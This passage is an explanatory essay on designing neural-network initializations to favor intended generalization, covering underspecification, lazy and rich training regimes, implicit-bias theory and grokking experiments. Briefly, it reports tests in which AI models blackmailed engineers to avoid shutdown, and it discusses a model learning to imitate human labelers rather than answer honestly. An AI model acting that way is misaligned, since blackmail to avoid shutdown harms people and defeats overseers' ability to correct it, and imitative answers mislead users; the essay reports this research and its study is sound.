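# Designing the initialization of neural networks to favor intended generalization

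## What a starting point is and what counts as the intended generalization

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network gives the right outputs on a collection of examples. The values of the weights before the first step, usually random, are the network's initialization, or starting point. Many different settings of the weights can fit the same examples but behave quite differently on new inputs. Designing an initialization for generalization means trying to choose a starting point from which training ends at the solution the designer wanted.

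In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) to label strings of parentheses True or False. Two rules fit all the training examples. Under the counting rule, a string is True if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Under the nesting rule, the closing parentheses must also never outnumber the opening ones when read from the left, so that each closes one already open. Every training string either satisfied both rules, like `(())`, or broke both, like `(()`, so a network could reach perfect training accuracy by counting alone.

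The counting and nesting rules disagree on strings like `())(()`, which has three parentheses of each kind but whose third symbol closes nothing. After training, every network was at least 99% accurate on new strings of the kind used in training. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, 66 of the networks answered True every time, as the counting rule does. Another 28 answered False at least 90% of the time, close to what the nesting rule gives. The rest fell in between, including 18 that went by the first symbol alone, answering True whenever it was an opening parenthesis.

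Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on inputs of a kind absent from training. Li and colleagues counted the nesting rule as correct, so a network that follows it perfectly scores 100% and one that follows the counting rule perfectly scores 0%. If they had counted the counting rule as correct, the same networks' scores would be reversed.

The spread came partly from the design of the networks, since none with a single layer learned to nest, and partly from chance. Li and colleagues trained each design with five random seeds for the initial weights and three for the order of the training data. A seed is the number that fixes a computer's random choices. In the most extreme cases, changing just one of these seeds moved OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. Data order affected the outcome about as much as the initial weights did.

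### Why the training data leave the solution open

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. In gradient descent, the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is θ ← θ − εg, where θ is the list of weights, g is the gradient (the slope of the loss in each weight, usually averaged over a small batch of examples), and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The weights stop moving where the loss is flat, and the procedure doesn't compare the point it has reached with other points of equally low loss.

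Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example with input (1, 1) and target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example perfectly. Because both inputs are 1, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and training that starts at (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5). On the new input (1, −1), the first model predicts 0 and the second predicts 3, because the prediction there is the difference between the weights, which the starting point alone determines.

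Implicit bias is a training procedure's preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well. In linear models like this one, gradient descent from zero finds the fitting solution with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Many practitioners also add weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training and so penalizes solutions that need large ones. In the two-weight model, it would slowly shrink the difference and bring both starts to nearly the same solution. Larger networks have many separate regions of low loss, so weight decay does not necessarily erase the influence of the start. Weight decay made behavior more uniform across the parenthesis networks, but it favored counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in those with two.

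Researchers had long known that such ties exist, but around 2019 they began to show how much the ties matter in practice. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. (Fine-tuning is a later, narrower stage of training that starts from the weights of a first, broad stage, pretraining.) On the standard test, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object, where a model has to recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored between 0% and 66.2%.

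In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is forecasting an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this rate, and a β of 0.5 with four infectious days gives the same rate, 0.25, as a β of 0.35 with ten. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model from different starting values of D, they got widely varying forecasts. Pairs of β and D that fit the observed cases equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

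Full-sized networks behave the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photos averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photos it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Scores on ordinary photos were not reliably related to scores on corrupted ones, so a developer could not have used the ordinary test to pick the copies that handle corruption better.

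In another kind of failure, the unwanted rule is the better predictor on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected a doctor's judgment, so a network that ignored them would probably have scored worse. A different starting point is a poor remedy in this case because training itself pushes the network toward using the marks. It is most likely to help when the wanted and unwanted rules fit the training data equally or almost equally well.

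### What standard initialization schemes are for

Engineers have carefully designed initializations for many years, but their aim was to make networks easier to train. Before 2006, researchers had little success training networks with many layers. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) asked why gradient descent from random weights did so poorly on them.

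Part of Glorot and Bengio's answer is that each layer multiplies the variance of the signal. Each unit in a layer adds up n incoming signals, each times a weight. If the weights have variance Var(w), one layer multiplies the signal's variance by about n·Var(w), and d layers multiply it by that factor to the power d. Unless the factor is close to 1, the signal shrinks toward zero or grows out of control. The same happens to the gradients that travel backward during training, with the size of the next layer, m, in place of n. Glorot and Bengio wanted a factor of 1 in both directions, so they set the variance of the weights to 2/(n + m) as a compromise between the two layer sizes.

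Their derivation assumed roughly linear units. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reworked it for rectified linear units, which pass positive signals on and turn negative ones into zero. This halves the mean square of the signal at every layer, so the weights need a variance of 2/n to make up for it. Over 30 layers, that factor of two compounds to about a billion, and a 30-layer network that stalled completely under the older scheme trained under the new one. On a 14-layer network that both schemes could train, the error rate was 33.82% with the new scheme and 33.90% with the old, and He and colleagues saw no clear advantage for either. They compared the two only on ordinary test images, so their results don't show whether the networks learned different rules under the two schemes.

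Developers of large language models still choose initializations for training stability. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the open model OLMo 2, whose initial weights are all drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. This scheme replaced an earlier one because it made training steadier, with no loss spikes in a setup prone to early ones. *SIGMA* (2025) reports similar reasons for the initialization of a model with 200 billion weights: smoother loss curves and fewer gradient spikes. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) covers models that route each input to a few of many specialized subnetworks. Its rule for the initial weights also preserves the size of signals passing forward and backward through the network, and its measurements do not cover the quality of the trained model.

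Each of these schemes fixes a starting scale, meaning the overall size of the initial weights. That scale can introduce an implicit bias toward some solutions, even though none of the schemes was designed to select among them. D'Amour and colleagues had this in mind when they listed initialization schemes "chosen for trainability" among the choices made for convenience that can determine how a network behaves in real-world use.

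### What a designer can set

The simplest way to change the starting point is to scale every initial weight by the same constant. A network with larger initial weights can often fit the data while its internal features barely change (the lazy regime), whereas one with smaller initial weights tends to build new features (the rich regime).

A designer can also set the relative scale of the layers, making one layer's initial weights larger compared with another's. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found that two-layer transformers learned one of two ways to sort numbers depending on their initial weights, and that varying the scale across layers could steer which one they learned. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), a mathematical analysis of very simple networks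 trained in two stages, also finds that relative scale is crucial.

A starting point can also determine which weights exist. Setting a weight to zero and holding it there removes a connection, and the remaining network may be unable to express an unwanted rule. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. A network with connections from every pixel to every unit learned to classify by location. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across the whole picture, could not have taken that shortcut. Such restrictions fall between initialization and network design.

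Meta-learning can find starting weights that favor the intended generalization, so no one has to work them out by hand or know what they should look like. A computer trains networks on many small tasks and adjusts their shared starting weights until a network that begins from them learns further tasks in the desired way.

A full pretrained model is also a starting point, though calling it an "initialization" stretches the word. A language model at the end of pretraining already has knowledge and habits, and its weights are initial only relative to the fine-tuning that comes next. But as with training from random weights, the designer wants to know which of the rules that fit the new data the network will learn. This use of the word is also old. Glorot and Bengio described pretraining as "a particular form of initialization" and pointed to evidence that it put the weights in a region from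 which training reached solutions that generalized better. Developers of large models train them in several stages, so they choose a starting point for every later stage, whether or not they think of it that way.

Starting from pretrained weights does not eliminate underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 image classifiers from the same pretrained weights, varying the fine-tuning seed and the initialization of the newly added weights. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 points on ordinary photos and 0.8 points on pixelated ones.

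### Which generalization counts as intended

The intended generalization is the rule the designer wants among those that fit the training data. In the star and moon pictures, a network can classify by shape, location, or number of white pixels, since moons are smaller than stars. Most people would want it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures makes shape the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues say the choice is "in the eye of the beholder". Designers don't always want a network to decide as people do. In medicine, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, designers may want it to do better than people.

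High accuracy on the usual test set can't replace this definition, because that set comes from the same source as the training data and the competing rules score equally well on it. With the skin-cancer images, the intended rule might even score lower than a competing one.

The intended generalization is not always the simplest solution. In the sorting experiments of Gatmiry and colleagues, one solution used only the first of the network's two attention layers, which pass information between positions in the input, and the other used both. The simpler solution failed on lists longer than those in training, while the more complex one sorted them almost perfectly. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the simpler solution worked better on long lists. A starting point that always favored simple solutions would help with one of these tasks and hurt with the other, so the designer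 has to know which solution to favor.

The hardest case is a model that may know more than the people who train it. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. The model could learn an honest solution, which translates what it represents about the world into words, or an imitative solution, which predicts what the human labeler would say. (Alignment researchers also call the honest solution the "intended model" or "direct translator", and the imitative one the "instrumental model" or "human simulator".) Both give the same answers to the training questions. They differ on questions where people would be wrong or have no idea, which is where an honest model would be most useful. Developers cannot reliably score answers to those questions, so they cannot use OOD accuracy to tell which solution the model learned.

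### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can prove mathematically which solution gradient descent reaches from a given starting point, and why, but only for networks far simpler than the ones in use. In small experiments like the one with parentheses, they can change only the initial weights over hundreds of runs, so they can establish that the starting point caused a difference. They also have a short list of rules the network might learn in these experiments, which nobody has for a language model.

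Experiments with constructed starting weights, whether sparse or meta-learned, test the stronger claim that a designer can build in a preference on purpose. Their usefulness depends on how much the designer had to know about the right answer beforehand, because a construction that needs the intended rule spelled out in full is of little use when nobody can write the rule down.

Fine-tuning experiments are closer to practice but harder to interpret. Two pretrained models have different weights because they learned from different data. Researchers need careful controls to tell whether fine-tuning depends on some general property of the weights, such as their scale, or only on what the model has already learned.

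Studies of large language models bear most directly on the systems people use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how far safety training carries over to new situations in Anthropic's Claude models. It builds on earlier tests in which models from several companies took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training runs on models this large cost too much to repeat over hundreds of seeds, and developers often change the data and the training method together. Such a study can therefore show that earlier training shifts later behavior, but it will seldom isolate which property of the starting weights was responsible.

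## Theory: how the scale of the starting weights selects a solution

Multiplying every initial weight by the same constant can change which solution training reaches, even if the network's initial output stays the same. For a few simple models, researchers have worked out which solution each starting scale leads to. The simplest of these calculations needs only a little calculus and shows why the starting scale matters and why no single scale is right for every task.

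### Lazy training

A network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way, but near the starting point a straight-line approximation works well. The output is roughly its initial value plus, for each weight, the distance the weight has moved times a fixed slope:

h(w) ≈ h(w₀) + Dh(w₀)(w − w₀)

Here h(w) is the network's output with weights w, w₀ is the starting weights, and Dh(w₀) is the list of the output's slopes at w₀. The slopes act as features. As long as they stay fixed, training only adjusts how much of each feature to use, as in ordinary linear regression. If the weights move far enough from w₀, the slopes change, and the network has learned new features.

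Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, asked when the straight-line approximation holds until the end of training, and they named this case lazy training. Earlier proofs had found it in extremely wide networks. Chizat and colleagues showed that width is not essential: scaling up the output makes almost any model lazy, provided the initial output is close to zero. For squared error, training is lazy when the following number is much smaller than 1:

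κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ × ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

The first factor is the gap between the initial output and the targets y*. D²h(w₀) measures how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. When the slopes are steep, a small movement of the weights closes the gap and leaves the slopes nearly unchanged. Multiplying the output by a constant α multiplies both the slopes and their rate of change by α. Because κ divides by the square of the slopes, it falls in proportion to 1/α.

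Larger initial weights have the same effect. In a network with q layers of rectified linear units and no added constants, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c to the power q. For smooth models with an initial output of exactly zero, Chizat and colleagues proved that the weights move only order 1/α over any fixed length of training, and that the outputs stay within order 1/α of the straight-line approximation. If the initial output were not zero, larger weights would also produce large random outputs that training would have to undo. Researchers usually make it zero by pairing each unit with a copy whose output has the opposite sign.

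Lazy networks are easy to analyze and fit their training data reliably, but they often generalize worse. Chizat and colleagues generated data from a small network with three hidden units and trained larger two-layer networks on it. From smaller initial weights, the trained units lined up with the three original ones. From larger weights, the network fitted the data about equally well while its units barely moved. With 100 inputs, test error rose with the starting scale until it matched that of the linear approximation. Because the data came from only three units, this test suited training that learns a few good features.

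### From a starting scale to a penalty

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved a model in which both the lazy and the rich regime appear. It is linear regression in disguise. The prediction is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, with one coefficient for each input, but each coefficient is a difference of two squares:

β_i = w₊,i² − w₋,i²

Training adjusts the w's, which all start at the same value α. Every coefficient therefore starts at zero whatever α is, so networks with different values of α give identical outputs until training begins. The second square allows a coefficient to become negative.

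A small change in w changes w² in proportion to w, so the gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight itself. The weights grow or shrink like money at compound interest. If the training steps are infinitely small (an idealization called gradient flow), w₊,i becomes α·exp(s_i/2) and w₋,i becomes α·exp(−s_i/2), where s_i is a running total of the training errors multiplied by the i-th input. Subtracting the squares gives

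β_i = α²(exp(s_i) − exp(−s_i)) = 2α² sinh(s_i)

With a single training example x, the running total is s_i = x_iν, where ν is one number shared by all the inputs. The solution has to fit the example, which determines ν. With several examples, s_i is a sum of such terms, one per example.

Woodworth and colleagues then looked for a penalty that is lowest at exactly these solutions. Suppose some β has the lowest penalty among all those that fit the data. The slope of the penalty in each β_i must then be a weighted sum of the examples' i-th inputs, because otherwise a small change in β could lower the penalty without spoiling the fit. The running total s_i is a sum of this kind, and rearranging the formula above gives s_i = arcsinh(β_i/2α²). A penalty with this slope is

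Q_α(β) = α² Σ_i q(β_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

Whenever gradient flow reaches a perfect fit in this model, that fit has the smallest Q_α of all perfect fits. This penalty results from the way the weights grow, not from a term added to the loss.

The function q gives the penalty on a single coefficient. It is zero at z = 0 and has the same value for z and −z. Its argument, β_i/α², is the final coefficient relative to the starting scale, and the sum runs over all inputs. The factor α² in front multiplies every term equally, so it does not affect which solution has the lowest total penalty.

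If α is large, every β_i/α² is close to zero, where q(z) is about z²/4. The penalty is then roughly proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients (the squared ℓ2 norm). If α is tiny, β_i/α² is huge for every non-negligible coefficient, and q(z) grows like |z| log|z|. The logarithm changes so slowly that it is nearly the same for all of these coefficients, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the sum of their absolute values (the ℓ1 norm).

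Minimizing the ℓ2 norm favors spreading a prediction over many inputs, because two coefficients of 0.5 have half the squared ℓ2 norm of a single coefficient of 1. Their ℓ1 norm is the same as the single coefficient's, so minimizing the ℓ1 norm gives no such preference for spreading. The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm therefore tends to be sparse, with nonzero coefficients only on the few inputs that contribute most to the prediction per unit of coefficient.

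### One data point and three starting scales

Take a single training example with input (1, 2) and target 2. Any coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fit it perfectly. The solution that training reaches has β₁ = 2α² sinh(ν) and β₂ = 2α² sinh(2ν), and solving for ν at three starting scales gives these results:

| Starting weights α | Solution (β₁, β₂) | Output on the new input (1, 0) | Growth of the largest weight in training |
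|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.39, 0.80) | 0.39 | 1.2 times |
| 0.1 | (0.10, 0.95) | 0.10 | 9.8 times |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0.995) | 0.01 | 100 times |

The fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (0.4, 0.8), and the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0, 1). Training from α = 1 already ends close to the first, and training from α = 0.01 ends close to the second. At α = 1, the penalty Q_α is lower for (0.4, 0.8), at about 0.20 compared with 0.25 for (0, 1). At α = 0.01, it is lower for (0, 1), at about 8.2 compared with 9.3 for (0.4, 0.8).

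Compound growth explains the difference. The second input is twice the first, so the exponent of its weights is twice as large. When the weights start at 1, they grow little to fit the example, so both exponents stay small and the second coefficient ends up about twice the first. When they start at 0.01, a weight has to grow about a hundredfold. Over that much growth, doubling the exponent makes the second coefficient about a hundred times the first. When they start at 10, training is fully lazy, and the largest weight only moves from 10 to 10.02.

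Suppose the true rule is y = x₂, which uses a single input. The right answer on (1, 0) is 0, and the smallest start comes within 0.01 of it. If the true rule is instead the dense one, y = 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂, the right answer is 0.4, so the smallest start is off by about 0.4, while the start at 1 is nearly right. Both rules fit the training example perfectly, so nobody could tell from the data which start to use.

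A preference for sparse rules does not determine which sparse rule is learned. The rule y = 2x₁ also uses one input and fits the example, and its answer on (1, 0) is 2. None of the three starts comes close to that answer. The ℓ1 norm favors the second input because that input is larger in the training example and so needs a smaller coefficient.

A second example would settle this two-input problem, unless it was a multiple of the first. Larger problems often have far more inputs than examples. If a few of the d inputs determine the target, the smallest ℓ1 solution can identify them from a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of d. Woodworth and colleagues point out that the smallest ℓ2 solution requires a number proportional to d. A designer who expects a sparse rule can therefore use far fewer examples by starting with small weights, provided the rule is in fact sparse.

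Training also starts slowly when the starting weights are close to zero, because the gradients are zero when all the weights are zero. Woodworth and colleagues proved that a moderately large α is enough to come close to the smallest ℓ2 norm, whereas some problems need an exponentially small α to come close to the smallest ℓ1 norm. In versions of the model with three or more layers, the starting weights don't need to be nearly as small. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest starting scale that still generalizes well.

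### Giving some weights a larger start than others

So far every weight has started at the same value. The general penalty allows a different start for each input, which offers a way to reach the third rule. If the weights on the first input start at 10 and those on the second at 1, the formulas give a solution of about (1.92, 0.04), and the output on (1, 0) is 1.92. The larger starting weights on the first input reduce the penalty for raising its coefficient.

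This works only while the starting weights are fairly large. Dividing both by a thousand, to 0.01 and 0.001, keeps their ratio but gives a solution of about (0.10, 0.95). Woodworth and colleagues found that as the overall scale shrinks toward zero, the penalty approaches the plain ℓ1 norm whatever the ratios were. A designer can use unequal starting weights to favor a particular input, but has to know which input to favor and accept a larger starting scale.

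The relative scale of the layers is a separate choice. In the model above, each squared weight represents two layers with equal weights. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) gives each layer its own weight, so that a coefficient is β_i = u₊,i v₊,i − u₋,i v₋,i. The solution has the same form as before, except that the starting value of u² + v² replaces 2α².

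The solution depends on more than the product uv, the natural measure of the starting scale. In the example above, starting with u = v = 0.01 gives a product of 0.0001 and the sparse solution (0.01, 0.995). Starting with u = 1 and v = 0.0001 gives the same product, but u² + v² is about 1 instead of 0.0002, and the solution is about (0.38, 0.81).

Azulay and colleagues describe the imbalance by a number s, which is 0 when the layers are equal and approaches 1 or −1 as one layer comes to dominate. The quantity uv/(1 − s²) controls the regime. In their simulations, where the true rule used only a few inputs, strongly unbalanced layers kept the test error high even at very small starting scales.

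Smaller starting weights do not always lead to sparse solutions, because the result also depends on how the network is wired. In the models above, each input has its own path to the output, whereas in a fully connected linear network, every hidden unit receives every input. For two-layer fully connected linear networks, Azulay and colleagues proved that starting close to zero leads to the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Trained on the single example above, such a network would end near (0.4, 0.8), and its output on (1, 0) would be about 0.4 instead of the sparse solution's 0.

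### Which layer should start smaller?

In a linear network, imbalance in either direction hinders feature learning. But Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) found in *Get rich quick* that the direction of the imbalance matters in networks of rectified linear units.

Their simplest model has one hidden unit. It multiplies the inputs by a list of weights w and the result by a single output weight a. The gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other, so a larger output weight makes the first layer learn faster. If both layers have the same learning rate, a² − ‖w‖² stays at the value the designer set at initialization throughout gradient flow.

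When a is much larger than w, this linear model behaves almost like ordinary linear regression. When w is much larger than a, training first rescales the initial function and changes its direction only slowly afterward, so if many solutions fit the data, it reaches one closer to the initial function's direction. This kind of initialization could preserve a preference that a designer had built into the initial function, but it would preserve a random direction just as well.

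A rectified linear unit is active for some inputs and inactive for others, and its incoming weights determine the boundary between them. If those weights start small and the outgoing weights start larger, the boundaries can shift quickly while the weights hardly change. The network then learns new features, even though it would count as lazy if judged by how far its weights move. If the first layer starts larger instead, the boundaries stay almost fixed.

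Kunin and colleagues tested this on the same kind of task that Chizat and colleagues had used, in which a small network generates the data. When the overall scale was small, networks whose first layer started with smaller weights learned units that aligned closely with those of the small network, and they reached the lowest test loss. Networks whose first layer started with larger weights did not align with those units at all.

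In further experiments, smaller starting weights in the first layer reduced the number of examples a network needed to learn an artificial hierarchical task. They also sharpened the edge detectors in the first layer of an image classifier and shortened grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and reaching good test accuracy.

*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) derives exact formulas for the whole course of training in two-layer linear networks with many inputs and outputs. It describes the relative scale of the two layers' starting weights by a number λ, which is zero when the layers are balanced, positive when the output layer starts larger and negative when the input layer does. When λ is near zero, the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first, in a series of S-shaped steps. When λ is far from zero in either direction, it learns all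 the patterns at the same rate. The layer that starts smaller takes on the structure of the task, while the one that starts larger hardly changes.

The formulas require uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and under that condition only one linear function fits the data best. The starting point therefore changes only how the network represents that function, though this difference can still matter later.

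Dominé and colleagues trained networks on a small set of living things whose features formed a hierarchy. They then trained each network on a new feature of one item while holding its other weights fixed. Networks that started with balanced layers or larger output weights extended the feature to other items according to the hierarchy, but networks that started with larger input weights did not. Networks that gave the same outputs on the original data could therefore generalize a new feature differently. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* examines how initialization affects generalization when networks are pretrained and then fine-tuned.

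### Classification losses

All the results so far use squared error, for which training can end at a perfect fit. Most image classifiers and language models train on classification losses, which approach zero as the model becomes more confident but never reach it, so larger weights can always lower the loss a little further.

*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) studies the difference-of-squares model with a loss of this kind. In the two-layer version, any finite starting scale eventually leads to the ℓ1 preference, because the trained weights outgrow the initial weights, however large those were. The designer may still have some control through the starting scale, because training can take a very long time to reach this limit.

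A network with large initial weights starts training in the lazy regime and moves toward the ℓ2 solution. To leave this regime, training has to reduce the loss to roughly exp(−α^D), where α is the scale of the initial weights and D is the number of layers. Moroshko and colleagues calculated the required losses for a two-layer network and a data set of only three points. Starting from α = 100, leaving the lazy regime requires a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. Even starting from α = 1, getting close to the ℓ1 limit requires a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero.

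Real training stops long before it reaches the limit. At realistic losses, the starting scale still affects the solution, and in the simulations the solutions at moderate scales matched neither the ℓ1 nor the ℓ2 extreme. Moroshko and colleagues found that networks with a smaller starting scale or more layers approached the limit sooner. They also found that when several solutions have the same smallest ℓ1 norm, the starting weights can determine which one a network reaches, even at the limit.

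### Rules that a random start cannot find

A penalty ranks the solutions that training can reach. Some rules are out of reach, at least in any reasonable time, because nothing in the untrained network resembles them even slightly. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, made this idea precise. They define the initial alignment between a target f and a network as

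INAL = max over units v of E_weights[(E_x[f(x)·v(x)])²]

For each unit v in the untrained network, E_x averages the product of the target and the unit's output over all inputs. The square of that average measures how strongly the two are correlated, regardless of sign. E_weights then averages this square over random draws of the initial weights, and the alignment is the largest of these averages across all units.

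Parity is the standard example of a target with very low alignment. It is the product of a list of inputs, each 1 or −1. Changing the sign of any one input reverses the sign of the product, so the output of a unit that adds up its inputs with random weights is almost uncorrelated with parity. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) shows more generally that targets with negligible alignment are sensitive to small amounts of noise in their inputs.

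Abbe and colleagues considered targets of this kind with n inputs and then added many irrelevant inputs. Suppose that as n grows, the initial alignment shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, while the network's size and the number of training steps grow no faster than some fixed power of n. They proved that a fully connected network trained by gradient descent with a little noise will then not beat guessing by any useful margin.

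The proof uses symmetry. Random starting weights don't favor any input, so training would have to work equally well whichever n inputs were relevant. The number of possible sets of n inputs is vast, and their targets are almost uncorrelated, so the gradient contains almost no information about which set is the right one.

The result holds when the initial weights are drawn independently from any single distribution, so a designer can't avoid it by making them larger or smaller. Abbe and colleagues note that it extends to any initialization that treats the inputs alike in the first layer, even if the relative scale of the layers changes.

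The theorem does not cover starting weights that are larger for the relevant inputs, such as the 10 and 1 in the two-input example. To choose them, the designer would again need to know something about the rule beforehand. The theorem also does not cover networks that are wired differently, although Abbe and colleagues generally found that lower alignment went with lower accuracy in experiments that included convolutional networks.

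### From solvable models to large networks

Some of these effects also appear in networks that nobody can solve exactly. Woodworth and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 10,000 rectified linear units to fit a curve through a few points. The network joined the points with straight lines when its initial weights were smaller and with smooth curves when they were larger. The shape of the smooth curves depended on the relative scale of the two layers. All the fitted curves passed through the same points and differed only between them.

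Woodworth and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It reached 100% training accuracy at every starting scale. Test error was about 1.4% when the initial weights were at most twice the usual size, and about 2.4% when they were at least 50 times the usual size. Training only the output layer gave 2.7%, so the networks with the largest initial weights had gained little from training their features. The initialization scheme of He and colleagues put the network just outside the lazy regime. This comparison, too, used only ordinary test images.

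A starting scale that works in a small network may not work in a large one, because the effect of scale also depends on width. Woodworth and colleagues trained a model to complete a table of 100 numbers from 60 known entries, where every row of the full table was a multiple of the same row. The model recovered the missing entries when its initial weights were small, but when they were large it fitted only the known entries and left the others at their random initial values. The change occurred where the square of the starting scale times the model's width was about 1, so a model 100 times as wide needs initial weights a tenth as large to stay in the same regime.

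In the difference-of-squares model, weight decay amounts to penalizing the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients, so with long enough training every starting scale should end near the sparse solution. A result about the starting scale that assumes no weight decay may therefore describe only an early part of training when weight decay is used.

For most networks, there may be no simple formula for which solution training selects. Azulay and colleagues cite a proof by Vardi and Shamir that no explicit function of the weights captures the implicit bias, even for a single rectified linear unit trained with squared error. Kunin and colleagues rely on a quantity that is exactly conserved only when training steps are infinitely small. Real training breaks this conservation because it takes larger steps on random batches of examples. Kunin and colleagues also say that their theory is hard to extend to deep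 nonlinear networks.

Proofs about small models can still rule out general claims about all networks. Even in models with a handful of weights, the starting scale can affect which solution a network reaches among those that fit its data, and smaller weights don't always favor sparse solutions. Recommendations about which scale to use are harder to transfer to large models. In the solvable models, a sparse rule is one that uses few of the inputs, which can be counted. A language model's features form during training, so a designer doesn't know in advance which rules will be sparse in terms of those features. The intended rule might need more of them than its competitors, or fewer.

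## Grokking experiments: how the starting scale delays generalization

The starting scale can change which solution a network reaches in the solvable models, but in experiments on larger networks it often changes how long the network takes to reach a good one. The best-known case is grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing.

Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022 on modular arithmetic, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed number. Modulo 97, for example, 50 + 60 is 13. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units on 40% of the 9,409 sums modulo 97 and tested it on the rest. Within a million steps it got every training sum right but barely beat chance on the test sums. After about ten times as many steps,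 its test accuracy suddenly jumped to 100%.

Lyu and colleagues then enlarged the initial weights by factors of up to 100, keeping the output layer at zero so that every network's initial output was zero. The jump came later in networks with larger initial weights.

This result concerns when a network generalizes. A designer who wants a network to learn a particular rule needs the stronger result that networks from different starting points still differ when training is over. A delay is easy to mistake for a lasting difference because, after a million steps, a network that will generalize at ten million can have the same accuracies as one that never will.

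### Larger weights that only memorize

Before anyone had described grokking, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, changed the scale of a network's initial weights so that it only memorized its training data instead of generalizing. They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units on three image datasets, including CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. They varied the standard deviation of the first layer's initial weights, mostly in tenfold steps, using values including 0.01 and 1.

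In one set of networks, each hidden unit computed the sine of its input. As the scale of the initial weights increased, these networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but their test accuracy fell to chance.

If the first layer barely moves, the network classifies new images by their similarity to training images, as measured by the hidden units. For sine units with random offsets, this similarity is proportional to exp(−σ²d²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the weights and d is the distance between two images. At a distance of 5, this expression is 0.88 when σ is 0.1 and about 0.000004 when σ is 1. With large weights, the network treats all images as unrelated, so learning one image's label doesn't help it predict another's. Mehta and colleagues proved that a similar expression limits the similarity in their own network, which had no offsets.

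Test accuracy also fell with rectified linear units, but it leveled off above chance. Making the networks four layers deep did not prevent the drop with either kind of unit.

Mehta and colleagues used no weight decay and stopped most runs once training accuracy reached 100%, which is when the long wait for generalization begins in a grokking experiment. Their results therefore show that larger initial weights led to a worse solution by the time the network had fitted the training data, but not that this solution would have persisted with more training.

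### Producing and removing the delay

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trained for longer and also varied weight decay. In their simplest experiment, they trained a small network on 100 examples to imitate another network with random weights. When the small network's initial weights were half the standard size, it generalized quickly with any amount of weight decay. When they were twice the standard size, it failed to generalize in 100,000 steps without weight decay, generalized late with a weight decay of 0.03, and generalized sooner with a weight decay of 1.

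They then produced delays on ordinary data, where networks with standard initial weights show none. To do so they enlarged the initial weights and used small training sets:

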